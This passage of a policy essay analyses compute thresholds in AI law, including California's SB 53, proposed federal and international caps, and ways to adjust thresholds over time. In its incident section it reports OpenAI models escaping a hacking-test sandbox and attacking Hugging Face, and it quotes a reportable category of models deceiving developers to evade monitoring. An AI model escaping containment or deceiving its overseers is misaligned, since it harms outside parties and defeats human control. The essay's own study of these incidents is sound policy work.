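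A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, with the same compute threshold. The objection about small models applies to this law too, though SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers. It also makes the threshold harder to change. A July 2025 version let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the law would keep up with the technology, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature had removed that power by September, and the committee's analysis of the final bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The legislature also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded all models below the compute threshold.

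Even after these changes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. One of the associations, CCIA, had welcomed higher export limits on computers in 1999. Anthropic supported the bill.

In place of the attorney general's power, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt these changes. In California, a bill passed in one year normally takes effect the following January, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would ordinarily not take effect until 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it would be ten times too high by the time it took effect.

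### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. If so, in its first year in force SB 53's threshold missed some of the models it was meant to cover.

The disclosure seems to conflict with a figure from David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI. Sacks objected on 30 November to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because it was about a hundredth of leading models' compute, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure would put leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs.

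Both figures could be correct. Sacks's figure is plausible for the largest models, since Grok 4 had already used about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025. McCandlish was describing most of one company's releases. A company that released one model at 10^27 and five below 10^26 would fit both descriptions, and so would an industry in which some companies rely on larger training runs than others.

"Leading" can also refer to size or to ability. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. Its model would match one that took 10^27 operations about a year earlier:

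ln(10^27 / (9 × 10^25)) / ln 10 ≈ 1.05 years

If the largest models of the day were no better than that year-old model, the smaller model would be at the frontier. A legislature can't determine from a figure for the largest training runs whether its threshold covers the most capable models.

Part of the difference could also come from how companies count compute. A model distilled with 5 × 10^25 operations from a teacher that took 10^27 is above 10^27 if the count includes the teacher and below California's threshold if it doesn't. All of these explanations are consistent with how developers now work, and McCandlish's disclosure isn't enough to tell which is right.

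Anthropic has an interest in this dispute because it wants federal legislation, and evidence that the existing threshold misses important models supports a lower one. Still, the disclosure fits Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. It also casts some doubt on forecasts of how many models will cross each threshold, which assume that models will keep getting larger along with the largest training runs.

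Under SB 53, a company keeps some duties even when one of its models falls below the threshold. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company with one such model therefore remains a frontier developer, and employees who work on its most serious risks keep their whistleblower protections.

Most of the other duties depend on the individual model. By the time it releases a model above the threshold, a frontier developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not have to publish any of this for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if that model is its most capable. The developer may publish the same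 information voluntarily, but the law does not require it to keep doing so.

An unreleased teacher model is easier for the law to cover. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. If a distilled model is below 10^26 but its teacher is above it, the state should therefore learn about the teacher's risks, but the summaries are confidential and cover only internal use.

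### An incident that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature had called timely reports of critical safety incidents essential. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reports.

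The official did not necessarily mean the compute threshold. Under SB 53, a developer has to report an event only if the model involved took more than 10^26 operations to train and the event is a "critical safety incident". That term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
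- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The remaining possibility is deception, which does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

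KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to this definition. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both claims are slightly too broad. Deception can be reportable even if it causes no harm, and the exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. Even then, the state would have had to show that the models' behaviour involved deception and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

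McCandlish gives a different explanation, saying that California's own review of its AI laws, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, blames the reliance on a compute threshold. The state published the review on 18 November. Newsom had ordered it in September through *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked for recommendations on four changes to the law, none of which concerned compute. One was to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones.

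The recommendations fit both explanations. California's official announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), includes a proposal for wider incident reporting, which would correct the definition. The state also proposes baseline standards for all AI developers, which suggests that it no longer wants to rely on compute to decide whom the law covers.

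For the Hugging Face incident, though, the officials' reading of the definition meant that OpenAI did not have to report, however much compute the models had taken to train. The compute threshold may have been a second reason. KQED reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, but OpenAI does not usually publish its training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether either was above 10^26. If both were below it, SB 53 would only have encouraged OpenAI to report, even under a much wider definition.

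State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill's threshold was also 10^26, combined with a cost test, and the state agency would not yet have had to revise it by July 2026. If Wiener is right, the models must have been above the threshold, and the main difference between the two bills is what they count as an incident. If the models were below the threshold, SB 1047 probably would not have covered the incident either.

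OpenAI did notify the authorities in the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research group. The EU has a lower compute threshold than California, but it also requires companies to report more kinds of incidents, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the threshold's effect. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reportable incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt. GovAI also points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after a company reports an incident.

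Since a report requires both a covered model and a covered event, correcting only one of the two conditions may achieve little. Let p be the share of serious incidents that involve models above the threshold, and q the share that fit the definition. If the two are independent, the law catches a share of

p × q

With invented values of p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the share is 10%. Broadening the definition to cover every serious incident would raise it to 50%, while lowering the threshold to include every relevant model would raise it only to 20%. The values for California are unknown, but the Hugging Face case suggests that q was low in 2026, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that p was well below 1.

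OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation based on the review after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). For now, the review has not changed SB 53's threshold or its definition of an incident.

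### Whether a federal threshold should be 10^25

The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic is about what Congress should do. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, citing the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of human control. His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. The threshold under discussion is 10^25 FLOP, the same as in the EU.

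The case for a threshold as low as 10^25 operations rests largely on McCandlish's disclosure. If models trained with less than 10^26 operations can advance the frontier, a federal law that copied California's threshold would miss some of the models it was written for. A threshold of 10^25 would cover any of those models that used at least a tenth of California's number. Companies that sell large models in Europe already have to meet European duties from 10^25 upwards, so they could reuse some of that work to comply with the federal law.

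Sacks objects that the threshold would burden smaller companies and independent developers whose models are far less capable than the leading ones. Large companies can absorb the cost more easily, so regulation would give them an advantage. The EconoTimes report doesn't estimate the cost, but suppose, for illustration, that assessments and outside testing cost $3 million per model, whatever its size. A 10^25 run costs $20 million at the B200 rent of $6.62 an hour, so the $3 million would add 15% to its cost. It would add 1.5% to the cost of a 10^26 run and 0.15% to the cost of a 10^27 run.

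The strength of Sacks's objection depends on the duties a law imposes. Publishing a few pages about a model would cost a small developer little, but having evaluators inside the company would cost much more. If the government could also block a training run, a start-up might lose months of work while waiting for a decision. Amodei's plan includes these heavier duties, so the objection is stronger against it than against a law like SB 53.

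Sacks's argument from the hundredfold gap is weaker. The gap is between 10^25 and the largest training runs, but some Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26, less than ten times the proposed threshold. A model above 10^25 might therefore be much closer to the frontier in ability than the gap suggests.

Congress could also set a threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would apply only to runs that cost about $100 million or more. It would include the relevant Claude models if they took about 9 × 10^25 operations, but not if they took 2 × 10^25. McCandlish's statement that they used less than 10^26 is consistent with both figures, so Congress would need the compute figures for individual models.

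A company-size test would address much of Sacks's objection more directly. If Congress combined a compute threshold of 10^25 with California's revenue test of $500 million, most start-ups and independent developers would be exempt, however much compute they used. Lowering the threshold would then mainly add models from large companies, which can afford to comply.

The revenue test can miss some frontier developers, because a company can raise enough money from investors to train a frontier model before it earns much from customers. MiniMax, the Chinese company that spent $141 million on computing for research and development in about a year, had far less than $500 million in revenue at the time. California also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passed $500 million in February would not count as large until the following January. The test would also cover some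 companies that Sacks might want to spare, such as a bank or a retailer that trains one model above 10^25 for its own customers. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which stops a large firm from avoiding the rules through a small subsidiary but makes the test more likely to cover companies like these.

SB 53 has a compromise that Congress could copy at a lower compute threshold. A frontier developer below the revenue limit must publish basic facts about its models and report critical incidents, while one above it must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If Congress set the compute threshold at 10^25, a small developer would have to tell the government about a serious incident but wouldn't need to pay for outside testing. Its model could still be as dangerous as a large company's, and the government might learn this only after something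 had gone wrong.

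## How long a fixed threshold lasts: combined estimates

Better training methods and cheaper chips would immediately start to change the meaning of any threshold Congress chose. If a capability now takes R times the threshold, the compute it needs will fall to the threshold in t = ln R / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. A g of 3 describes pretraining up to 2023, 10 is a reasonable guess for recent years, and 60 is an extreme estimate. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar improves by 49% a year.

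### Filters miss capabilities before they burden start-ups

Suppose Grok 3's capabilities required 10^26 operations when xAI released it in February 2025. Developers could then match those capabilities with 10^25 operations, the European threshold, by March 2027 if g is 3, February 2026 if g is 10, or September 2025 if g is 60.

But those capabilities may never have needed 10^26 operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3's benchmark score about a week later, and according to Willison (2025), Anthropic said it was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations. R is then 2 instead of 10, and the margin lasts 7.6, 3.6 or 2 months at the three rates. A regulator who calculates the margin from the largest model's compute would expect it to last more than three times as long.

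Another estimate comes from a reader's forecast in the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and scored 65.9 on a benchmark index. The reader predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The compute required would thus fall 13-fold in a year, so a tenfold margin would last 11 months, or between 7 and 21 months across the interval. Scher also thought the forecast quite likely, although the two had disagreed about Scher's method. The reader expected real capabilities to spread more slowly than one would infer from the scores.

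For the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, the relevant capabilities are those that now take about 10^27 operations to produce. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took about that much. It assumes hardware equal to 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. This is a guess based on the size of data centres, not a disclosed figure. If a capability took 10^27 operations in mid-2026, developers could produce it with 10^26 by August 2028 if g is 3, by mid-2027 if g is 10, and by January 2027 if g is 60. The two faster rates put that date before January 2028, the earliest that California could ordinarily bring an amended threshold into force.

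The date when 10^26 becomes an ordinary commercial run is harder to estimate because it differs between companies. For the largest AI companies, it already is one. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100s, and 1% of that could complete 25 such runs a year at 40% utilisation. By 2028, on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, most new models above 10^26 will use less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, so the threshold will mostly capture models behind the frontier. Smaller companies will reach this point later. If the $204 million cost of a 10^26 run on rented B200s falls in line with chip prices, it will reach $50 million in mid-2030 and $10 million in mid-2034.

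David Sacks has made a stronger claim about the proposed federal threshold of 10^25, warning in October that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A training run of that size costs about $20 million on B200s, and the cost would fall to $1 million in mid-2034. Well-funded start-ups would be affected from about 2028, but most companies in Silicon Valley won't be training models of that size for years.

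At a g of 10, a 10^26 threshold starts to miss important capabilities in 2027, covers many models behind the frontier by 2028 and begins to cover start-ups in the 2030s. At a g of 3, the first two problems begin at about the same time.

### Limits on hardware

The American rule on rented computing requires a licence above 12 million TPP, enough for about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. Depending on g, it would take 2.1 years, one year or seven months before a customer just below that limit could produce a capability that requires 10^26 operations today. Cheaper chips don't shorten these times, because the rule limits the chips' total speed regardless of their price.

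As computing power gets cheaper, the rule applies to more customers. Based on Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, 12 million TPP of chips cost about $8.6 million. If performance per dollar keeps growing at 49% a year, the same computing power will cost $1 million by mid-2031. A limit meant for large AI customers would then also cover fairly small ones, unless the government raised it.

### Caps in international proposals

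*How to Catch a GPU* tabulates the limits in four proposals: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The last column shows how long each cap would block a capability that takes 10^27 operations today.

| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Monitoring or licence above (FLOP) | Years at g = 3, 10 and 60 |
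|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 6.3, 3.0, 1.7 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | – | 4.2, 2.0, 1.1 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 0 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 0 |

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set a cap of 10^27 operations, but *A Narrow Path* also limits the speed of a computing cluster to 10^19 FLOP/s, while *Keep the Future Human* allows 10^20. At 40% utilisation, a cluster would need almost eight years to reach the cap at the lower speed limit and nine and a half months at the higher one. In practice, *A Narrow Path* would therefore hold a one-year run to about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, an eighth of its stated cap.

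Governments could lower a cap as methods improve, provided they could still find anyone who broke it. *The Closing Window* lists detection as one of two conditions for a cap to work: advanced models must need large clusters that governments monitor, and models trained below the cap must stay harmless. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates how small a cluster can be and still be found by inspectors. Satellites can find most facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling towers. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. A facility with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

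The next table shows when such facilities could produce a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. It assumes a year of training at 40% utilisation and the best methods available when training starts. Sixteen H100s is the largest group of chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.

| Computers | Operations in a year | Years at g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
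| 10,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 H100s | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| One consumer graphics card | 2.6 × 10^21 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| One consumer card, improving 49% a year | 2.6 × 10^21 at first | 7.0 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

The single graphics card is the extreme case. A card that performs 210 trillion operations per second completes

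2.1 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP

in a year, about 38,000 times less than 10^26. With better algorithms alone, and counting from December 2026, someone could start such a run in mid-2036, mid-2031 or mid-2029, and would have the model a year later. The last row adds hardware gains by replacing ln g with ln(1.49 × g), which assumes that consumer cards improve as fast as data-centre chips do per dollar. This saves two and a half years at the slowest rate but only three months at the fastest.

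In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats the single card as the point where compute-based governance would probably fail, but he gives no date for it. He argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. The table suggests that a cap would be at serious risk of failing long before anyone could train a dangerous model at home. At a g of 10, within two years a container of 100 H100s is enough to train one. A single successful run may also be enough to defeat the cap, because a model that needed 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few, and no government can verify that another has deleted every copy.

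Several assumptions behind the table could be too favourable to inspectors. The satellite estimate applies to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. With active concealment, *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. More efficient chips will also fit more computing into a building of the same size. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a violator might split a large run among data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small ones. As a remedy, they see promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to send out a model's answers but too little to coordinate training.

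Other assumptions favour the violator. One is that the violator can obtain the chips, which is much harder for 1,000 H100s than for one graphics card. Another is that the violator can keep up with the best methods without the large experiments that produced them. An agreement that restricted research would make keeping up even harder.

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations has already renewed doubts about caps. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post's example is Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster able to use them. A commenter replies that the most dangerous capabilities may take more compute. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods save a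 factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. Both numbers are guesses, and even if they are right they are not very reassuring, because 8,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in a year, and a cluster of that size is slightly too small for satellites to find reliably.

### Why the rates may change

The longer estimates extend constant rates far beyond the evidence. A 10^26 run uses almost 40,000 times as much compute as a run on one graphics card. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the methods that save the most compute in large runs save much less in small ones.

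If g is 10 until the compute needed has fallen to 10^24 and 3 from then on, the consumer card becomes sufficient after 7.4 years instead of 4.6. There may also be a minimum amount of compute below which no method can produce the capability. If that minimum is more than the card can supply, the card never becomes sufficient.

AI could make these dates earlier by speeding up research. If g is 10 for two years and the pace of research then doubles, so that g becomes 100, the card is sufficient after 3.3 years. A new way of training models could make the date earlier still, and could not be predicted from past trends.

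Recent data do not settle which is more likely. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR estimates that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Improvement in measured capability has not sped up as much. Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so METR's estimate is not an estimate of g. But it suggests that estimates of g based on loss alone, which were probably too low for earlier models, could now be too high.

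### Faster than the old export limits

The supercomputer and encryption limits lost their value more slowly than training thresholds do, as the life of a tenfold margin shows:

| What changed | Doubling or halving time | Life of a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 21 months | 5.8 years |
| Code-breakers' computing power, as Blaze and colleagues assumed | 18 months | 5.0 years |
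| US supercomputer export limit, 1996–2002 | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| Compute for a given capability, g = 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| Largest training runs | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
| Compute for a given capability, g = 10 | 3.6 months | 1.0 year |
| Compute for a given capability, g = 60 | 2.0 months | 0.6 years |

The supercomputer limit rose at roughly the rate that hardware improved. A training threshold would have to fall about four times as fast as that limit rose to follow algorithmic progress at a g of 10, or rise almost three times as fast to follow the largest training runs.

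Theory, history and trend data all indicate that a fixed threshold needs revising within a few years. Legal experience suggests governments need about as long to revise one. President Clinton's administration left the civilian supercomputer limit unchanged for three and a half years, and no government appears to have changed an AI threshold after it took effect.

The evidence conflicts on whether a fixed threshold will come to cover too much or too little. Export officials mainly had the first problem, because desktop computers kept crossing limits meant for supercomputers. Forecasts of rapid growth in the number of models above a threshold suggest the same problem for AI. But the clearest failure of an AI threshold so far was to miss the Claude models below 10^26. Those models also conflict with the simple theory that new capabilities appear first in the largest training runs, unless they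 learned from larger models.

Encryption is a different kind of exception, because commercial demand and foreign competition drove up the limits much faster than cheaper computing required. A cap on training that faced similar pressure might be abandoned before better algorithms made it obsolete.

### What the estimates depend on most

For a cap, g matters far more than any other input. Raising it from 3 to 60 moves the consumer-card date from 9.6 years away to 2.6. At a g of 10, starting from 10^25 or 10^27 instead of 10^26 shifts the date by one year, and halving utilisation shifts it by less than four months. Using either end of Epoch AI's range for chip prices shifts it by less than two months.

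The comparison between Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that the starting margin can matter just as much for a filter near the frontier. The date when a threshold starts to burden smaller companies depends on chip prices and on what a legislature considers a small budget, not on g. The choice between $50 million and $10 million alone moves that date by four years.

In its essay on algorithmic progress, Epoch AI attributes much of the uncertainty about g to a shortage of good data, including missing figures for training compute. Regulators could reduce that part of the uncertainty by requiring developers to report each model's training compute, even if only confidentially, and by testing the models on the same tasks every year.

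## Thresholds that adjust over time

A legislature can keep training compute as its measure and adjust the threshold over time, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 forecast of the cost of matching a model trained with 10^26 operations. That cost was over $150 million at the time and was forecast to fall to $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030. A regulator who wanted to keep covering models of that ability would end up supervising anyone with a few data-centre chips, which sold for about $30,000 each.

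Heim and Koessler describe two broad ways to move a threshold. Regulators can revise the number from time to time, or the law can contain a rule that moves it automatically. Heim and Koessler would also let regulators override an automatic rule, because regulators' understanding of which models are risky will improve.

### Reviews and expiry dates

Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review compute thresholds at least once a year. They suggest the American list of dangerous pathogens and toxins as a possible model, which the responsible agency must review at least every two years. Heim and Koessler suggest checking a threshold at least every couple of months.

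How often an agency reviews the number is only part of the delay. Let T be the years between reviews and L the years from a review until the new number takes effect. If the number was right at the time of the review and capabilities keep getting cheaper by a factor of g a year, then just before its replacement takes effect it is too high by a factor of

g^(T + L)

| Review every | Delay before the number takes effect | Error at g = 3 | Error at g = 10 |
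|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | One year | 27-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Year | One year | 9-fold | 100-fold |
| Year | Six months | 5-fold | 32-fold |
| Two months | Six months | 2-fold | 5-fold |

California's process, in which yearly recommendations ordinarily take about a year to become law, corresponds to the second row. A two-year cycle is far too slow for AI, though it may suit pathogens.

With yearly reviews and a one-year delay, an agency can reduce the error by calculating the right threshold for the middle of the year in which it will apply. At a g of 10, the threshold would then be about 3 times too low at the start of that year and 3 times too high at the end. This works only if the agency forecasts g accurately.

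Congress could also shorten the delay by letting an agency issue rules that take effect before it collects public comments, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests. The paper also cites a survey of federal agencies, all of which said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to conduct reviews when they were given a clear interval, such as "at least every three years", so a deadline is probably better than a general instruction to keep the threshold current.

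Lobbying is harder to fix. A company just above the threshold knows what it would gain from a higher one, while the people a lower threshold might protect don't know that they would benefit. Industry pressed to loosen both the computer export limits and SB 53. A legislature could require the agency to publish the data and calculations behind each change.

Expiry dates are meant to address the opposite problem, in which nobody makes a decision. Suppose a 10^26 threshold takes effect in January 2027 and expires after 18 months. By then, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen 5-fold if g is 3 and 32-fold if g is 10. The legislature or agency would have to renew or replace the threshold.

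When legislators must renew or change a threshold by a set date, what happens if they do neither affects whether companies want a vote. If the duties lapse, companies that dislike the law only have to block the vote. If the threshold instead falls to 10^25 FLOP, which would cover more models, those companies have a reason to want a decision. SB 1047 had a weaker default, since its original number would have stayed in force if the agency missed its deadline. NIST avoids the problem for encryption by publishing the replacement key length together with the date the old one expires.

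An expiry date can also fall in the middle of a training run. A company that started a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in May 2028 would not know whether the law would cover the finished model. The legislature could apply the old threshold to any run that began before the expiry date, though companies might then rush to start runs before that date.

Reviews and expiry dates do not resolve the conflict between the two trends, because the agency still has to choose one number. But they let people consider things a formula leaves out, such as test results showing that a whole class of models is harmless.

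### A schedule in the law

With automatic indexing, the legislature chooses a rate once and the number changes every year without further decisions. If the starting threshold is T₀ and the law divides it by r each year, the threshold after t years is

T₀ / r^t

The table shows a threshold that starts at 10^26 in 2027 and falls by two-thirds each year. The costs assume the December 2026 rent of $6.62 an hour for an Nvidia B200, with prices falling in line with Epoch AI's 49% trend. The last column shows how much compute it would have taken in 2027 to match a model at the threshold, if g is really 10.

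| Start of year | Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the threshold | 2027 compute for the same capability, if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^26 | $204 million | 10^26 |
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $10 million | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.3 million | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| 2032 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $110,000 | 4.1 × 10^28 |

If g is 3, the indexed threshold stays at the same level of capability, as intended. If g is 10, developers can build a model in 2030 that would have needed 37 times the original threshold in 2027, and still stay below the new threshold. If g is 2, the threshold falls too fast, and by 2030 it covers models that would have needed only 3 × 10^25 operations in 2027.

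Companies would know the threshold years ahead, and they could lobby over it only when the legislature wrote or amended the law. But the legislature would have to agree on a rate, which is hard when estimates of g differ so much. Governments can index pensions to inflation because a statistics office measures prices every month, but no public body measures g. And g might change abruptly if AI speeds up research.

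Indexing also makes the regulator's caseload grow faster. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, a fixed threshold covers about nine more new models each year than the year before. If the threshold instead falls threefold each year, the ratio of the largest run to the threshold grows about twelvefold a year instead of fourfold, and the yearly increase in new models covered rises to about 16.

If g is 10, a threshold with an index of 3 would fall too slowly to keep covering dangerous capabilities, yet by 2030 it would also apply to a start-up with $2.3 million to spend on a training run.

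An index makes more sense for a cap, which is meant to hold capability down, so the burden on small developers matters less. But governments can't lower the cap without also lowering the number of chips they allow outside monitored facilities. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, anyone may keep 16 H100s outside these facilities, enough to perform about a fifth of the capped 10^24 operations in a year. If the cap fell threefold a year, it would reach that level in about 18 months, and after that anyone with 16 chips could exceed it within a year, unobserved. Reducing the permitted number of chips at the same pace would, according to *The Closing Window*, make tracking harder and more intrusive.

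### Multiplying operations by an efficiency factor

Instead of guessing a rate in advance, a regulator could measure how efficiently each developer trains its models. *Effective compute* is the raw number of operations multiplied by an efficiency factor:

E = C × e

A threshold can account for better training methods by using C × e, where C is training compute and e is how many times more compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of a reference year. The threshold is then stated at that year's level, much as economists express prices in the dollars of a particular year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of 10^25 operations at the 2023 level.

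Suppose two companies each train a model with 3 × 10^24 operations. The first uses methods 20 times as efficient as those of 2023, so its model counts as 6 × 10^25 operations and is above the threshold. The second still uses 2023 methods, so its model counts as 3 × 10^24 and is below it. An index would treat the two models alike, although the first is much more capable.

The result depends heavily on how the regulator measures performance. A threshold of 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency would fall to about 5 × 10^23 raw operations after three years if the regulator used loss on standard texts and efficiency improved 2.7-fold a year, the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found. It would fall to about 2.4 × 10^21, roughly 200 times lower, if the regulator used benchmark scores and efficiency improved 16-fold a year, Scher's median.

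Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now because, like capability test results, it can't be measured before training and companies could game it. Publishing effective compute next to raw compute would also reveal how good a company's methods are, which might intensify competition. They think companies are better placed to use the measure internally, for example to decide when a model in training is due for a safety check.

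They still consider it promising, and suggest that researchers could agree on a basket of benchmarks to make it something like "GDP per capita" for AI. Even then, it would help with only one of the two trends. A perfect efficiency factor would keep the threshold at a constant level of capability, but as that level became cheaper to reach, the law would cover more and more small developers. It also wouldn't account for whether society had become better protected against the models. And a regulator who can measure every model's performance well enough to calculate the factor might as well use performance itself as the threshold.

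### A fraction of the largest run

A relative threshold moves in the other direction. Kumar and Manning describe one in which the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. Extra duties apply to any model trained in the following three months with at least a tenth of that model's compute.

The largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If a company then disclosed a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 the next quarter.

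Setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run keeps the caseload fairly steady, and a regulator can choose the fraction to suit its staff. Kumar and Manning forecast that 6 to 8 new models a year would exceed a threshold of about a third of the largest run, about 15 would exceed a tenth, and 20 to 24 would exceed about a thirtieth.

The drawback of a relative threshold is that it exempts increasingly capable models. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and g is 10, the compute that today's methods would need to match a model just below the threshold rises 50-fold a year. Even if g is 3, it rises 15-fold. The regulator could keep supervising models that were above the threshold when they were released, but a new model with the same abilities and less compute would be exempt.

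The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run. If it used the extrapolated figure of 5 × 10^27 for December 2026 instead of the largest known run, the threshold would be ten times higher, at 5 × 10^26. The higher threshold would exempt all the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, some of which the lower threshold might cover.

Developers could report their compute confidentially, but anyone who knew the threshold could multiply it by ten to get the size of the largest run. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact figure with little downside, since a threshold doesn't need to be precise.

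The frontier can also be defined by rank. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compares several ways to select frontier models from a database and favors choosing those that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. This requires data only on the largest models, whereas "the top 5%" changes whenever someone adds small models to the database. A ranking would suit a regulator with limited staff, but a company could not tell whether its model was in the top ten without knowing how much compute its competitors had used.

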